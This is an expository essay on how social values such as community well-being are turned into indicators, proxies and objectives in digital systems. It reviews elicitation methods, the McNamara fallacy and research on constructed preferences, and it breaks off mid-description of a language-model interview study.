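# Turning social values into observable indicators, and how values that resist elicitation or measurement are lost in digital systems

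## What it means to turn a social value into an indicator

Operationalisation means specifying what to observe, and how, to judge whether a value holds in practice. School districts do this when they rate teachers by the change in their pupils' test scores, and social media engineers do it when they count clicks to judge whether people get anything from a feed. Social values are things that a group or society considers good or important, such as fairness, privacy or community well-being. A computer cannot act on these values directly. It works on the numbers and text that people supply, so a value affects its output only through something observable that stands for that value.

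Definitions of "value" are fairly similar, but neither of the two below specifies what an engineer should count. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by engineers and social scientists on the systems that choose what people see online, uses a definition from design research, in which values are "what a person or group of people consider important in life". *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (Shahin, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) quotes the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives.

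### The vocabulary on one example

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a neighbourhood discussion platform and wants it to promote community well-being. Residents post about lost cats, break-ins and babysitters, and other residents click and reply. The company's database holds only the posts, clicks and replies.

Community well-being is a construct, an abstract quality that people cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can. The company's team therefore has to decide what would be a sign of it. Suppose their criterion, the condition for counting the value as fulfilled, is that a newcomer who asks for help gets it. An indicator is a sign used to judge whether the criterion is met, here whether a newcomer's first question gets an answer. The observable is the quantity recorded for the indicator in a given case, for example 64 of 100 first questions answered in March.

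The team could also skip all this and use the total number of replies as a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the value that matters. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, write out the same shortcut for socioeconomic status, which researchers often measure by income alone. Carried over to the platform, with *w* for well-being, *r* for the true number of replies and *r̂* for the number in the database, it reads:

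*w* = *r* and *r̂* = *r*, therefore *w* = *r̂*.

This involves two assumptions. The first, that the database counts replies correctly, is probably true apart from some spam. The second equates well-being with replying, but an argument about parking may draw 200 replies while the offer of a spare cot draws one, after which two neighbours meet. The measure would score the argument 200 times higher than the offer. Jacobs and Wallach trace many of the harms in the literature on unfair software to such mismatches between a construct and its measurement. They want researchers to state and test their assumptions before anyone uses the numbers. Using a proxy is not wrong in itself, since, as Stray and colleagues observe, a measurement rarely captures everything people mean by a value.

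An objective is the function that a computational system is built or trained to maximise. In the recommender systems that Stray and colleagues describe, it is typically a weighted combination of predicted user reactions and other signals. The neighbourhood platform might rank each post by

score = *a* × P(click) + *b* × P(reply),

where P stands for a predicted probability and the team chooses the weights *a* and *b*. An indicator can sit on a dashboard for years without ever entering this formula.

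The last term, elicitation, means any procedure for finding out what people value, by asking or observing them. The team could send out a questionnaire, hold interviews in the library, or study what residents click on. Different research methods reveal different values, and *How to see values in social computing* (2014) compares methods on this point.

### Values, preferences and groups

Clicks show at most a preference, which ranks one option above another. For example, a resident might open the thread about a burglary before the one about a street party. A value is something a person cares about and may use to rank options. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) distinguishes what people really care about from what they choose given their current understanding of the options.

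The burglary click could come from concern for safety, boredom, or a habit of scrolling in bed. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences mix values with impulse, social pressure and addiction, and that a ranking alone cannot separate them. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. Economists can set aside choices made under addiction or correct for known biases. Edelman and colleagues answer that each such correction needs a judgment from outside the preferences, since somebody has to decide which choices count as addicted.

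A value and its indicator are easy to confuse in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers from the field. In 79% of them the researchers neither defined nor described values, in 90% they treated values as measurable, and in 82% they used preferences as a stand-in for values. The sample is tilted toward these results because Smart and colleagues collected papers that cite four well-known works, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles. The percentages may be lower elsewhere, but the habit still matters because those four works did much to define the technical field.

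Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows one result of turning social values into an indicator. It trains a model to produce the responses that people will probably rate highly. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, annotators considered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the training then reduced their feedback to a single reward signal that did not distinguish a deep moral commitment from a passing taste.

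People may express different values depending on whether they are asked as householders or as members of a community, and whether they answer alone or in discussion with others, as Valuing Nature's *Demystifying shared and social values* explains with regard to the natural environment. A resident filling in a form at home may want news about parking on her own street, but at a residents' meeting she may want the feed to help newcomers settle in. Both answers can be sincere, and adding up the forms filled in at home will not produce the answer from the meeting. Some values, such as trust within a neighbourhood, also belong to the group in a stronger sense, because one resident cannot have them alone.

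Smart and colleagues report that most alignment researchers take the individual view, but the evidence is weak because their annotators agreed on that question only 61% of the time. This is hardly better than chance after the usual correction for chance agreement.

### Four points at which a value can drop out

A value can be lost at four points on the way to a decision: nobody names it, no procedure elicits it, nobody finds an indicator for it, or nobody gives it any weight. In each case the platform operates as if the value did not matter, but the remedies have little in common.

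Suppose the founders list safety, mutual help and belonging as parts of community well-being. Nobody mentions the dignity of people without accounts whom residents discuss, such as the man who sleeps in the bus shelter and appears weekly in posts about "suspicious" strangers. The founders will find this omission hard to notice, because he was not at the meeting and no form has an empty field for it. Software research also neglects some values. Shahin and colleagues cite an earlier review of 1,350 software engineering papers, of which 216 dealt directly with human values, and these covered privacy and security well but hardly touched on social justice. In education, Edelman and colleagues describe how political pressure keeps the debate focused on test scores, while the aim of raising creative or well-rounded citizens goes unspoken.

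Belonging did make the founders' list. To learn what it means to residents, they add a pop-up question to the app, "How satisfied are you with your feed?" People respond as users, so their answers are about the app. In the community hall, some of them might have said that nobody under thirty comes to anything any more. Residents who deleted the app because they felt so out of place never see the question.

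Now suppose the elicitation goes well, and residents agree in long interviews that they most value being able to knock on a neighbour's door. The database doesn't record this. Replies might even fall as this kind of trust grows, since neighbours who know each other can talk in person. Unless the team finds an indicator elsewhere, perhaps in a yearly survey, the value will stay in the interview notes.

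Finally, suppose the team has an indicator. A survey shows that newcomers feel less welcome each quarter, and the team can even predict how much a given post will help. Call that prediction *N*. The ranking formula becomes

score = *a* × P(click) + *b* × P(reply) + *c* × *N*,

and *c* is zero, because nobody wanted to risk a fall in clicks. The feed is then identical to the one residents would have had without the survey. Stray and colleagues describe how such choices come about in large companies: when a change serves a value but lowers engagement, the clicks and other everyday behaviour that a platform tracks, staff negotiate over whether the gain justifies the loss. Pressure from outside the team also bears on the weights. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for the platform, "ad impressions" for advertisers and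 "quarterly revenue" for the market.

### From measuring what is easy to denying the rest

The American pollster Daniel Yankelovich described how organisations persuade themselves to accept such losses. In a 1971 speech, he warned marketers against relying too heavily on numbers and named the mistake the McNamara fallacy. Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, had managed the Vietnam War by statistics such as the count of enemy dead. By one account, when McNamara was listing measures of progress in 1962, Brigadier General Edward Lansdale told him the list lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara wrote it down in pencil, then erased it and told Lansdale he could not measure it.

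Yankelovich set out four steps and gave a verdict on each:

1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. This is "okay as far as it goes".
2. Disregard what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number. This is "artificial and misleading".
3. Presume that what is hard to measure is not very important. This is "blindness".
4. Say that what is hard to measure does not exist. This is "suicide".

Measuring what is easy is a reasonable start. Reply counts are easy for a platform to collect, and they show when a newcomer's question goes unanswered. The danger is in letting the available data determine what the measure is for. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives the example of the h-index, a score for a scientist's contribution that its inventor, the physicist J. E. Hirsch, recommended partly because anyone could compute it from a citation database. In machine learning, many benchmarks consist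 only of multiple-choice questions because these are easy to score. The result can be what *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine-learning systems in materials science* (2025) calls "phantom progress", where scores rise but real-world performance does not.

Leaving out a value that is hard to measure is a decision, and whether it is a bad one depends on how people handle the omission. A team can leave trust between neighbours out of a quarterly report, say that it has no good measure yet, and keep looking for one. Entering an invented score of 5 out of 10 is worse, because the next reader cannot tell it from a finding.

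The first error of reasoning is to conclude that a value matters less because it is hard to measure. Its importance depends on people's lives, not on the instruments and budgets that determine how hard it is to measure. If the platform's interviewers lost their funding, trust between neighbours would be no less important. The second error is to conclude that the value does not exist, which is a larger leap and also stops people from looking for it.

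### Why software sharpens an old problem

People in an organisation can act on a value even if its reports leave that value out. A volunteer moderator who finds 200 replies attacking one family can move the thread down the page, even though no rule mentions cruelty and no database column records it. A program that ranks by clicks and replies moves the thread up, because it responds only to its inputs and its objective. If a team sets a value aside "for now", the program acts as if that value did not exist.

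In *Street-Level Algorithms*, Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) argue that officials and algorithms differ in when a rule can be reconsidered. They build on the political scientist Michael Lipsky's work on street-level bureaucrats, the police officers, judges and teachers who turn policy into decisions about particular people. Such an official can rethink the purpose of a rule before deciding an unfamiliar case. An algorithm applies the boundary it already has, and its designers can revise that boundary only afterwards, if someone reports the mistake.

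Their example is Facebook's ban on nudity. In 2008 mothers protested against the company's treatment of their breastfeeding photos, and Facebook changed its policy to allow them. Its moderators then met cases that the new rule did not settle, such as whether a photo shows breastfeeding if the baby is not feeding or the child is much older. They debated the reasons for the rule and decided which photos to allow. The nudity detector that Facebook used later simply removed several of these kinds of photo, based on its training.

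Jacobs and Wallach describe a more serious case that Human Rights Watch reported in Universal Credit, the British benefits system. The software added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period. A person who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit in May. A clerk looking at both payslips would probably have recognised two ordinary monthly wages.

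Even so, officials do not reliably protect what the records leave out. Their unrecorded considerations include prejudice. Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge, for example, that a judge may dismiss cases against white defendants more readily. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) explains that people want officials to have discretion because policies have vague and conflicting goals and circumstances differ, but are uneasy about depending on one person's morality. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) argues that AI redistributes discretion among levels of an institution rather than simply abolishing it, and can leave frontline staff better informed. On the neighbourhood platform, the engineer who sets *a* and *b* for everyone now makes a judgment that the moderator used to make thread by thread.

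Language models reduce the contrast. A company can now instruct a model in ordinary words to favour posts that are good for the neighbourhood, and the model may detect cruelty in a thread without a rule for it. Edelman and colleagues doubt that this is reliable. If a company tells a model to "be helpful" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction does not settle whether helping means giving the answers or refusing, and the model may interpret it differently next time. The model also depends on what people give it, so residents' interview comments about knocking on a neighbour's door would affect the ranking only if somebody had put them into the instructions or the data.

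## Deciding which values are relevant

Before a team can put a value into a program's instructions or data, somebody has to name it. This usually means drawing up a list, and the people who do so make moral choices even if they think they are only recording values that already exist. Suppose the founders of the neighbourhood platform list "safety". That entry covers both a resident who fears burglars and a teenager who fears that neighbours will report him as one, though the two want opposite things from the feed. If the founders split the entry in two, they have to weigh one claim against the other. If they never ask a teenager, they won't know that the entry contains conflicting claims.

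No procedure removes these choices, but procedures differ in who makes them.

| Procedure | Who takes part | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made list, such as Schwartz's ten values | A researcher writes the list and respondents rate its entries | Scores that allow comparison between people and places | What a value means in the case at hand |
| Stakeholder workshop | A few users, professionals or staff, with a facilitator | Values specific to the system, with people's reasons | Concerns of anyone outside the room |
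| Questions from moral theories | People with some training in the theories | A long and varied collection of harms, benefits and virtues | Social and environmental values |
| IEEE 7000 process | Stakeholder representatives, project staff, executives and a trained facilitator | A ranked list with requirements for the system | Values that executives will not commit to |

### Schwartz's ten values

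Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, published in 1992 after surveys in 20 countries, lists ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Universalism includes equality and social justice, while benevolence means care for the people close to oneself. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle in which neighbours, such as power and achievement, tend to go together and opposites, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict.

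Schwartz's survey asks people to rate items such as "equality" or "pleasure" as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to the value) through 0 (unimportant) to 7 (supremely important). Osman and d'Inverno (2024) note in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* that Schwartz wanted researchers to reason from the order of a person's values. A person who rates every item 6 therefore reveals very little.

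Because everyone rates the same items, researchers can compare two towns, or one town in two years. Some have used the ten values to rank social media feeds. But respondents can only rate the items, so someone who calls equality unimportant has no chance to explain what they would count as equality.

Osman and d'Inverno ran into this problem with uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they wanted to keep out members who asked for help and never offered any. A later community used the app to support older people, who mostly ask for help and don't volunteer, so under the first definition they would have counted as unfair. This community understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Both communities could have given fairness a 7 without the scores showing that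 they disagreed about what it meant. Osman and d'Inverno build on Schwartz's theory of what values are, but the values themselves come from the people concerned.

### A workshop method for a medical app

Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, developed a method for running such conversations at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Their test case was Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease with dangerous flare-ups. The app estimates the risk of a flare-up from a questionnaire and measurements of blood oxygen, lung function and temperature, then gives advice. It burdens the health service if it sends patients to the doctor too readily, but patients suffer if it waits too long.

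The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They held a focus group with a general practitioner, a practice assistant, a pharmacist and two COPD patients. Responsibility was the group's main concern.
2. From these conversations they wrote two fictional user profiles and three short scenarios about responsibility.
3. They showed the scenarios to three people from their own institute in a two-hour workshop, and asked what the app should do and why. Participants first wrote on sticky notes for five minutes, so that nobody's opinion set the tone, and then talked. They had a list of common healthcare values to hand.
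4. The researchers sorted the notes and transcripts into ten values: trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable healthcare, responsibility, pressure on healthcare, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition.
5. To save time they kept three of these, namely autonomy, well-being and pressure on healthcare. Using the research literature, they broke each into measurable "contributors", such as pain and stress for well-being.
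6. A pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD herself or himself came to a second workshop of two and a half hours. Each picked the contributors that should matter most to the app's advice. The group then agreed on three and placed them on a gameboard, where the distances between them stood for differences in importance.
7. For every level of each contributor, the group laid down coloured chips to mark acceptable advice: care at home without medication, self-treatment with medication, or contacting a professional that day. Then they went back over combinations of contributors and over exceptions such as a pandemic.

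The group decided that the most cautious advice should always take priority. If any contributor recommended a professional, the app should too, whatever the others suggested.

The participants also corrected the researchers. The cards drawn from the literature included pain but not shortness of breath, although the latter is a common symptom of COPD and pain usually matters less. The participants wrote a card for shortness of breath themselves and ranked it among their top three. The three participants, all from healthcare, also agreed that a shortage of healthcare staff should not influence the advice, though one added that shortages are rare in COPD care and that cancer would be a different matter. Staff shortages are a main component of "pressure on healthcare", one of the three values the researchers had carried over from the first workshop, where three institute employees had found it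 important.

Each workshop had only three people, so changing one participant could have changed the result. Ziegfeld and colleagues present the values as an illustration of the method and want to repeat it with more representative groups. The researchers also partly chose the wording. Participants told stories but found it hard to name values, so the facilitator put the stories into terms of values and checked these with them where possible. "Judgment-free care", which came up when the group argued over whether the app should treat smokers differently, ended up under fairness. Seven of the ten values went no further because there was no time for them. This does no harm in a pilot, but a company on a deadline could lose a value in the same way.

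### Questions from moral theories

Another approach gives people questions that push them to look in different directions. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* reports a trial with 71 master's students in information systems. They analysed a bicycle courier app, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine platform, of which only the last was real. Each student answered three questions:

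- From utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences: what benefits and harms would widespread use bring to everyone affected?
- From virtue ethics, which is about character: what virtues or vices could it encourage in people?
- From deontology, which is about duty: which principles that you would want as universal laws would it support or damage?

The students produced 1,471 ideas, of which 1,264 concerned values or virtues. Two coders sorted these into 113 distinct values and virtues. The utilitarian question led to 583 of them, the virtue ethics question to 386 and the deontological question to 295. Answers to the virtue ethics question included 44 of the 47 virtues, most of which would probably never come up in an ordinary product meeting. One worry was that a child who always has a digital companion might become less courageous. The deontological question produced the fewest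 ideas, perhaps partly because it always came last, but the largest share of values that are good in themselves, such as freedom and equality.

Although nobody had given them a list, many students wrote down issues that were already in the news. More than half raised privacy in response to the deontological question, whichever product they considered. About half of all the ideas concerned the individual, such as health or convenience, and only 10.5% were purely social, which would include any about community well-being. The natural environment hardly appeared. The main text mentions only one environmental value, a greener city because couriers ride bicycles, although the appendix shows that a quarter of the teddy bear group named environmental protection.

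The students came from at least 14 countries, but they were a narrow group, with an average age of about 24. They answered on behalf of couriers, children and patients, whom the study did not ask. Using a moral theory can lead a student to think about a courier's character, but a courier may know things about the job that a student would not get from any theory.

### The IEEE 7000 process

IEEE 7000, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2021, combines the moral questions with stakeholder meetings. A company can follow its process from the first idea for a system to the system's technical requirements. *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann, 2021) and *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describe how it works.

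A facilitator called a Value Lead, who should know both ethics and engineering, brings together the project team and a broad group of stakeholder representatives. They answer the three moral questions, and a further one if the local culture has its own ethical tradition. The team then groups the answers around core values such as privacy, which might have informed consent as one of its "value qualities". Since people seldom think of every aspect of a value, the team uses law and philosophy to add what is missing from each group.

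Next, executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values. The team then turns each quality into a requirement, for example that a layperson must be able to understand what they are consenting to. All of this goes into a Value Register, so that someone can later trace a system feature to the value behind it. If the harms outweigh the benefits, the company should not build the system.

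Two of the seven ranking criteria are whether the organisation's leaders can accept responsibility for the priorities under their own principles, and whether the organisation can commit to them in its business mission. Both give executives a good deal of control over the list. At a Viennese telemedicine start-up, students identified 54 ways the platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote. Spiekermann reports that the chief executive was not keen to face the possible violations, let alone spend money on avoiding them, and concludes that the process has to start before the business model is fixed.

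Applying the standard also takes a lot of staff time and requires suppliers to open up their systems. The technology chief of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann and Winkler that it would change 80 to 85% of how one designs a system, but that he would use it again. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, so this favourable evidence comes from people with a stake in it.

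### The argument against value lists

Spiekermann justifies this effort by arguing that the ready-made lists of AI principles published by companies and public bodies overlook what is ethically relevant in a given situation. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 84 such documents and found 11 shared themes, the most common being transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy.

One of her examples is a pair of voice assistants in 2017. When a user said "I am so sad", Amazon's Alexa answered that it wished it had arms to cuddle the user. Yandex's Russian assistant replied that no one had said life was a fun event. One answer expresses compassion and the other toughness, and a child who grows up with either may learn from it. A developer could check both answers against the usual principles without noticing the choice between these values.

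This objection is weaker against Schwartz's list, where benevolence has room for compassion. Her other objection, which applies to any list, is that it "primes" people to find the values it contains. Students in Vienna analysed a system for tracking customers' location in a fashion shop, meant to help older shoppers. A group that had read a list containing privacy named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group, working without the list, went to the shop and talked to customers. This group found that the shoppers mostly wanted help, and cared less about privacy once they got help in return for their data.

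The example suggests that the list was to blame but cannot show it, because the second group also talked to customers, which could explain the whole difference. Her own process also uses lists, since the team checks the ranking against laws and human rights agreements before making it final. In the shop's case, this check moves privacy back up.

The results of open elicitation are hard to compare or repeat. A second group may raise other values, and a second pair of coders may sort the same remarks differently. Spiekermann and Winkler make a related criticism of Value Sensitive Design, an older approach with more than 200 case studies. They argue that it never gave companies a process they could follow consistently. Their remedy, the Value Register, lets an auditor see how a team arrived at its list, but it cannot ensure that another team would arrive at the same one.

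A standard list can also help people notice values they would otherwise miss. The students who used the moral questions covered nearly all of the 11 themes for every product, but they never raised transparency for the smart teddy bear. Anyone using a standard list would at least have asked what parents are told about the toy.

### How much people leave out of their own lists

Open elicitation relies on people being able to say what matters to them. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested this on familiar decisions by asking business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in choosing a degree programme or a summer internship. The students then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of about 30, and marked which of these they had already written down in some form. The ticked objectives they left unmarked were ones they recognised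 as their own but had not thought of.

| Decision | Participants | Relevant objectives, on average | Left out at first | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree programme, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 7.6 | 56% |
| Degree programme, executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 7.7 | 54% |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 7.9 | 53% |

The objectives students missed were important to them. In the second study, students ranked their ten most important objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones were their own. 35% had failed to write down the objective they now ranked first. In the internship study, students had a week to think and were making the actual decision. They rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

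People given a list may tick items just because they sound sensible. To check for careless rating, Bond and colleagues added an objective that no student had mentioned, and it scored only 2.9. This makes careless answers unlikely, but students may still have ticked some items too generously. The check also doesn't show whether their answers would stay the same if the question changed.

The same thing happened at Seagate, a disk drive maker that was setting up a software company in the 1990s. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each and combined their answers into a list of 39 objectives, which the managers accepted as the company's. On average, each executive had named 36% of them. The interviews covered objectives for society as well as for customers and shareholders, but only one executive named any for society.

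*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) is a follow-up that tested remedies. Giving people four sample objectives did not help. Those who saw the samples did not add significantly more objectives of their own than those who did not, and they later recognised more that they had missed (10.8 against 7.9). This is better evidence for Spiekermann's suspicion of priming than the shop example, because the groups differed only in their instructions.

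Asking people to look over their list again didn't help much either. They added 0.55 objectives on average. When the researchers first told them that most people miss more than half of their objectives, they added 2.77, and when the researchers also asked for at least nine more, they added 4.87. The added objectives were about as important to them as the original ones.

Bond and colleagues therefore recommend that people first write their own list, then try to double it, and only then consult a master list. In a group, each member should do this alone before anyone speaks. For the neighbourhood platform, this would mean asking residents open-ended questions first and showing them Schwartz's values or a list of AI principles afterwards. The experiments dealt with business students' personal decisions, so the numbers may not apply to social values. Reminders also won't help the founders think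 of the man in the bus shelter if they aren't already concerned with how he is treated.

### Which values get counted

Two large reviews show what institutions do with values that people have already named. In the first, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which has more than 130 member governments, spent four years assessing how people value nature and how governments use the results. According to Future Earth's *IPBES Report*, 82 experts worked on the assessment, drawing on more than 13,000 references.

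*Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment* (Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of specific value. Nature can be useful for some purpose, it can matter through people's relationship with it, and it can matter regardless of people. Policy mostly counts the narrow part of the first kind that has a market price. For example, gross domestic product includes the timber a company sells from a forest, but not what the forest means to the people who live beside it. Policies can also focus too narrowly on the third kind, as when conservation that protects biodiversity for its own sake shuts out local people who depend on the land for their living.

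Pascual and colleagues count more than 50 methods for valuing nature, so a lack of methods is not the main obstacle. But fewer than 5% of published valuation studies report that anyone used their results in a policy decision. The true share may be higher, because a government can use a study after it is published and the authors may never record it. Even so, the figure suggests that many values are measured but then don't influence decisions. Pascual and colleagues attribute much of the selection of values to power, which influences whose values are recognised in a valuation.

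The second review, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), examined 186 reports that developers published when they released foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications, and 248 sources from after release. Of the later sources, 211 came from outside evaluators, 17 from developers who tested only their own models, and 20 from developers who also tested other companies' models. The review recorded which of seven kinds of impact each report or source covered: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content.

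Developers' own reporting was sparse, often superficial, and declining on bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and rigorously, which they can do because anyone with access to a model can test its answers. But they cannot see how much electricity the developer uses or what its moderators earn, so the public depends on the company to report these impacts. In interviews, developers told Reuel and colleagues that such disclosures get low priority unless they help to sell the product or a rule requires them.

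Reuel and colleagues had to choose a fixed list to compare so many documents. They rejected some lists as too detailed to apply in practice and others as too general or too narrow. They also left out effects on people and society, such as trust, inequality and the concentration of authority, because these depend on how someone uses a model. Their count would exclude an AI system's effect on community well-being for the same reason.

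## Asking people what they value

Once a team has a list of values, it needs to know how much each one matters to people and what they would give up for it. The obvious way to find out is to ask them. Suppose the neighbourhood platform wants to know how much residents care about newcomers getting help. It could ask in at least four ways, each requiring something different of residents.

The team can ask residents to rate the importance of help for newcomers on a scale of, say, 1 to 7. The answers are comparable only if residents already have a view, understand "help" in the same way and use the numbers alike. Even then, the team can't tell from a 6 for helping newcomers and a 5 for local news how much news residents would give up for more help. Baron and Leshner (2000) raise this objection to surveys like Schwartz's in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*

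In a pairwise choice, the team shows a resident two versions of the feed and asks which is better. This forces a trade-off, but the team has to assume that she can weigh everything that differs between the versions and would choose the same one tomorrow.

In a willingness-to-pay survey, the team asks what she would pay each month for a feed in which newcomers get answers. The survey works only if she can put a price on that feed and is willing to state it.

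A guided interview relies least on participants having ready-made answers, because the interviewer talks them through examples and asks for their reasons. Participants still have to find the words, and the interviewer has to help without supplying them. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) argues that direct, emotionally neutral survey questions suit ethical values particularly badly, and suggests more indirect approaches that use narrative.

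### Is there a settled value to find?

Researchers who ask people what they value have usually assumed that people hold reasonably clear opinions, which careful questioning brings out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein dispute this in *Knowing What You Want* (1988). When people don't know what they want, the question helps shape their answer. A confusing question adds random error, while one that hints at a correct answer pushes everyone the same way. A question can also suggest that opinions on the matter are clearer than they are, which leads people to give judgments that are too extreme. In such cases, they write, "the method becomes the message". The platform could easily hint at a correct answer by asking "How much do you enjoy helping new neighbours?"

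Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, illustrates the dispute with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, and the second calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." If the first umpire is right about values, people have them just as they have a body temperature, and report them with some error. If the second is right, people know their values as directly as the multiplication table. If the third is right, people form a preference while they answer, and how the question is asked influences it. Psychologists call this a constructed preference.

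Slovic thinks the evidence favours the view that people construct their preferences when asked about them, at least for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, surgery or the environment. Much of that evidence comes from studies of gambling.

### Two gambles and two answers

In one experiment that Slovic describes, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered pairs of bets to people on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. One pair looked like this, with each chip worth 25 cents:

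| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips | (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9 chips |
| $ bet | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips | (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9 chips |

The players first chose the bet they would rather play. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the P bet put a higher price on the $ bet. This is called a preference reversal, because the same person ranks the P bet first when choosing and the $ bet first when pricing.

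Such a person can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose she prefers the P bet but prices it at 8 chips and the $ bet at 12. A dealer sells her the $ bet for 12 chips, lets her swap it for the P bet, and buys the P bet back for 8. She is 4 chips poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this to some participants who stuck to their answers.

The reversals seem to happen because people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down too little, so the 79 chips strongly affect the price. When they choose, they pay more attention to the odds. In a later experiment, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two. This fits the explanation, because the price was still in money but the prize was not.

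The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these results. They drew up 13 objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists and might have made people behave oddly, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which are present in a survey about community well-being.

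Reversals also occur with public goods. Irwin and colleagues asked people to choose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also to put a cash value on each. People tended to choose the air but give the computer a higher cash value, and 41% reversed their preference. A council could therefore justify either option with answers from the same residents, depending on which answers it used.

In another study, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives, at a higher cost per life, over a cheaper one. Other participants saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Judging by those numbers, only 4% would have chosen the more expensive programme.

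People may hold stable values even when their answers are unstable. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues studied how people choose and rate apartments. They explain the reversals by a change in how people weigh or combine an apartment's features, while the value of each feature to them stays the same. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, argues that people have ultimate standards but often lack the facts to apply them. Someone may care about wild animals but not know what an oil spill does to sea otters. She then has to construct her answer by guessing, even though she cared about animals before the survey.

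Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, who were among the first psychologists to question whether people have settled values, give a similar account in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006). They describe people as building specific preferences out of more basic values. A resident of the neighbourhood may be sure that people shouldn't humiliate each other and still have no ready answer about how far down the page a post naming a bad parker belongs. The team can reasonably ask her about the basic value, but it will have to help her work out where the post should go.

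### Helping people form a view

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, want survey designers to see themselves as architects who build an expression of value with the respondent, rather than archaeologists who dig one up. People asked for one overall judgment about something complicated usually consider fewer aspects than they think they do. Gregory and colleagues therefore want designers to find out which aspects matter to people, have them make trade-offs between these, and then combine the parts. If there is no existing value to check the result against, the quality of the procedure has to justify it.

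*Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, by Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel, describes two "public value forums" in West Germany, where selected members of the public worked on long-term energy policy. The forums combined group discussion with structured questions about the trade-offs.

The drawback is that the designer's own judgment affects which values are counted. One rule Gregory and colleagues propose is to exclude considerations that are legally or ethically irrelevant, such as whether a careless company or a storm damaged a habitat. That may be right for a court assessing the damage, but a respondent may care a great deal about who was to blame, and the designer has decided not to count this part of her view.

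Slovic reports a similar worry from the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who wrote about patients' consent to treatment. If a patient forms her preference while the doctor explains the options, the doctor helps to form it. MacLean wants doctors to do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but offers no simple rules. Fischhoff and colleagues point out that advertisers and politicians also try to influence how people work out what they want.

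Language models can now conduct the interview. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that learns what a person means by a value such as respect. In one of their studies, 21 people watched a computer-controlled farmer pick apples in a small grid of orchards, some of which belonged to others. The procedure was as follows:

1. The participant says whether the farmer is being respectful in a few varied examples, and why.
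2. The language model guesses which features the participant is going by and suggests others to consider.
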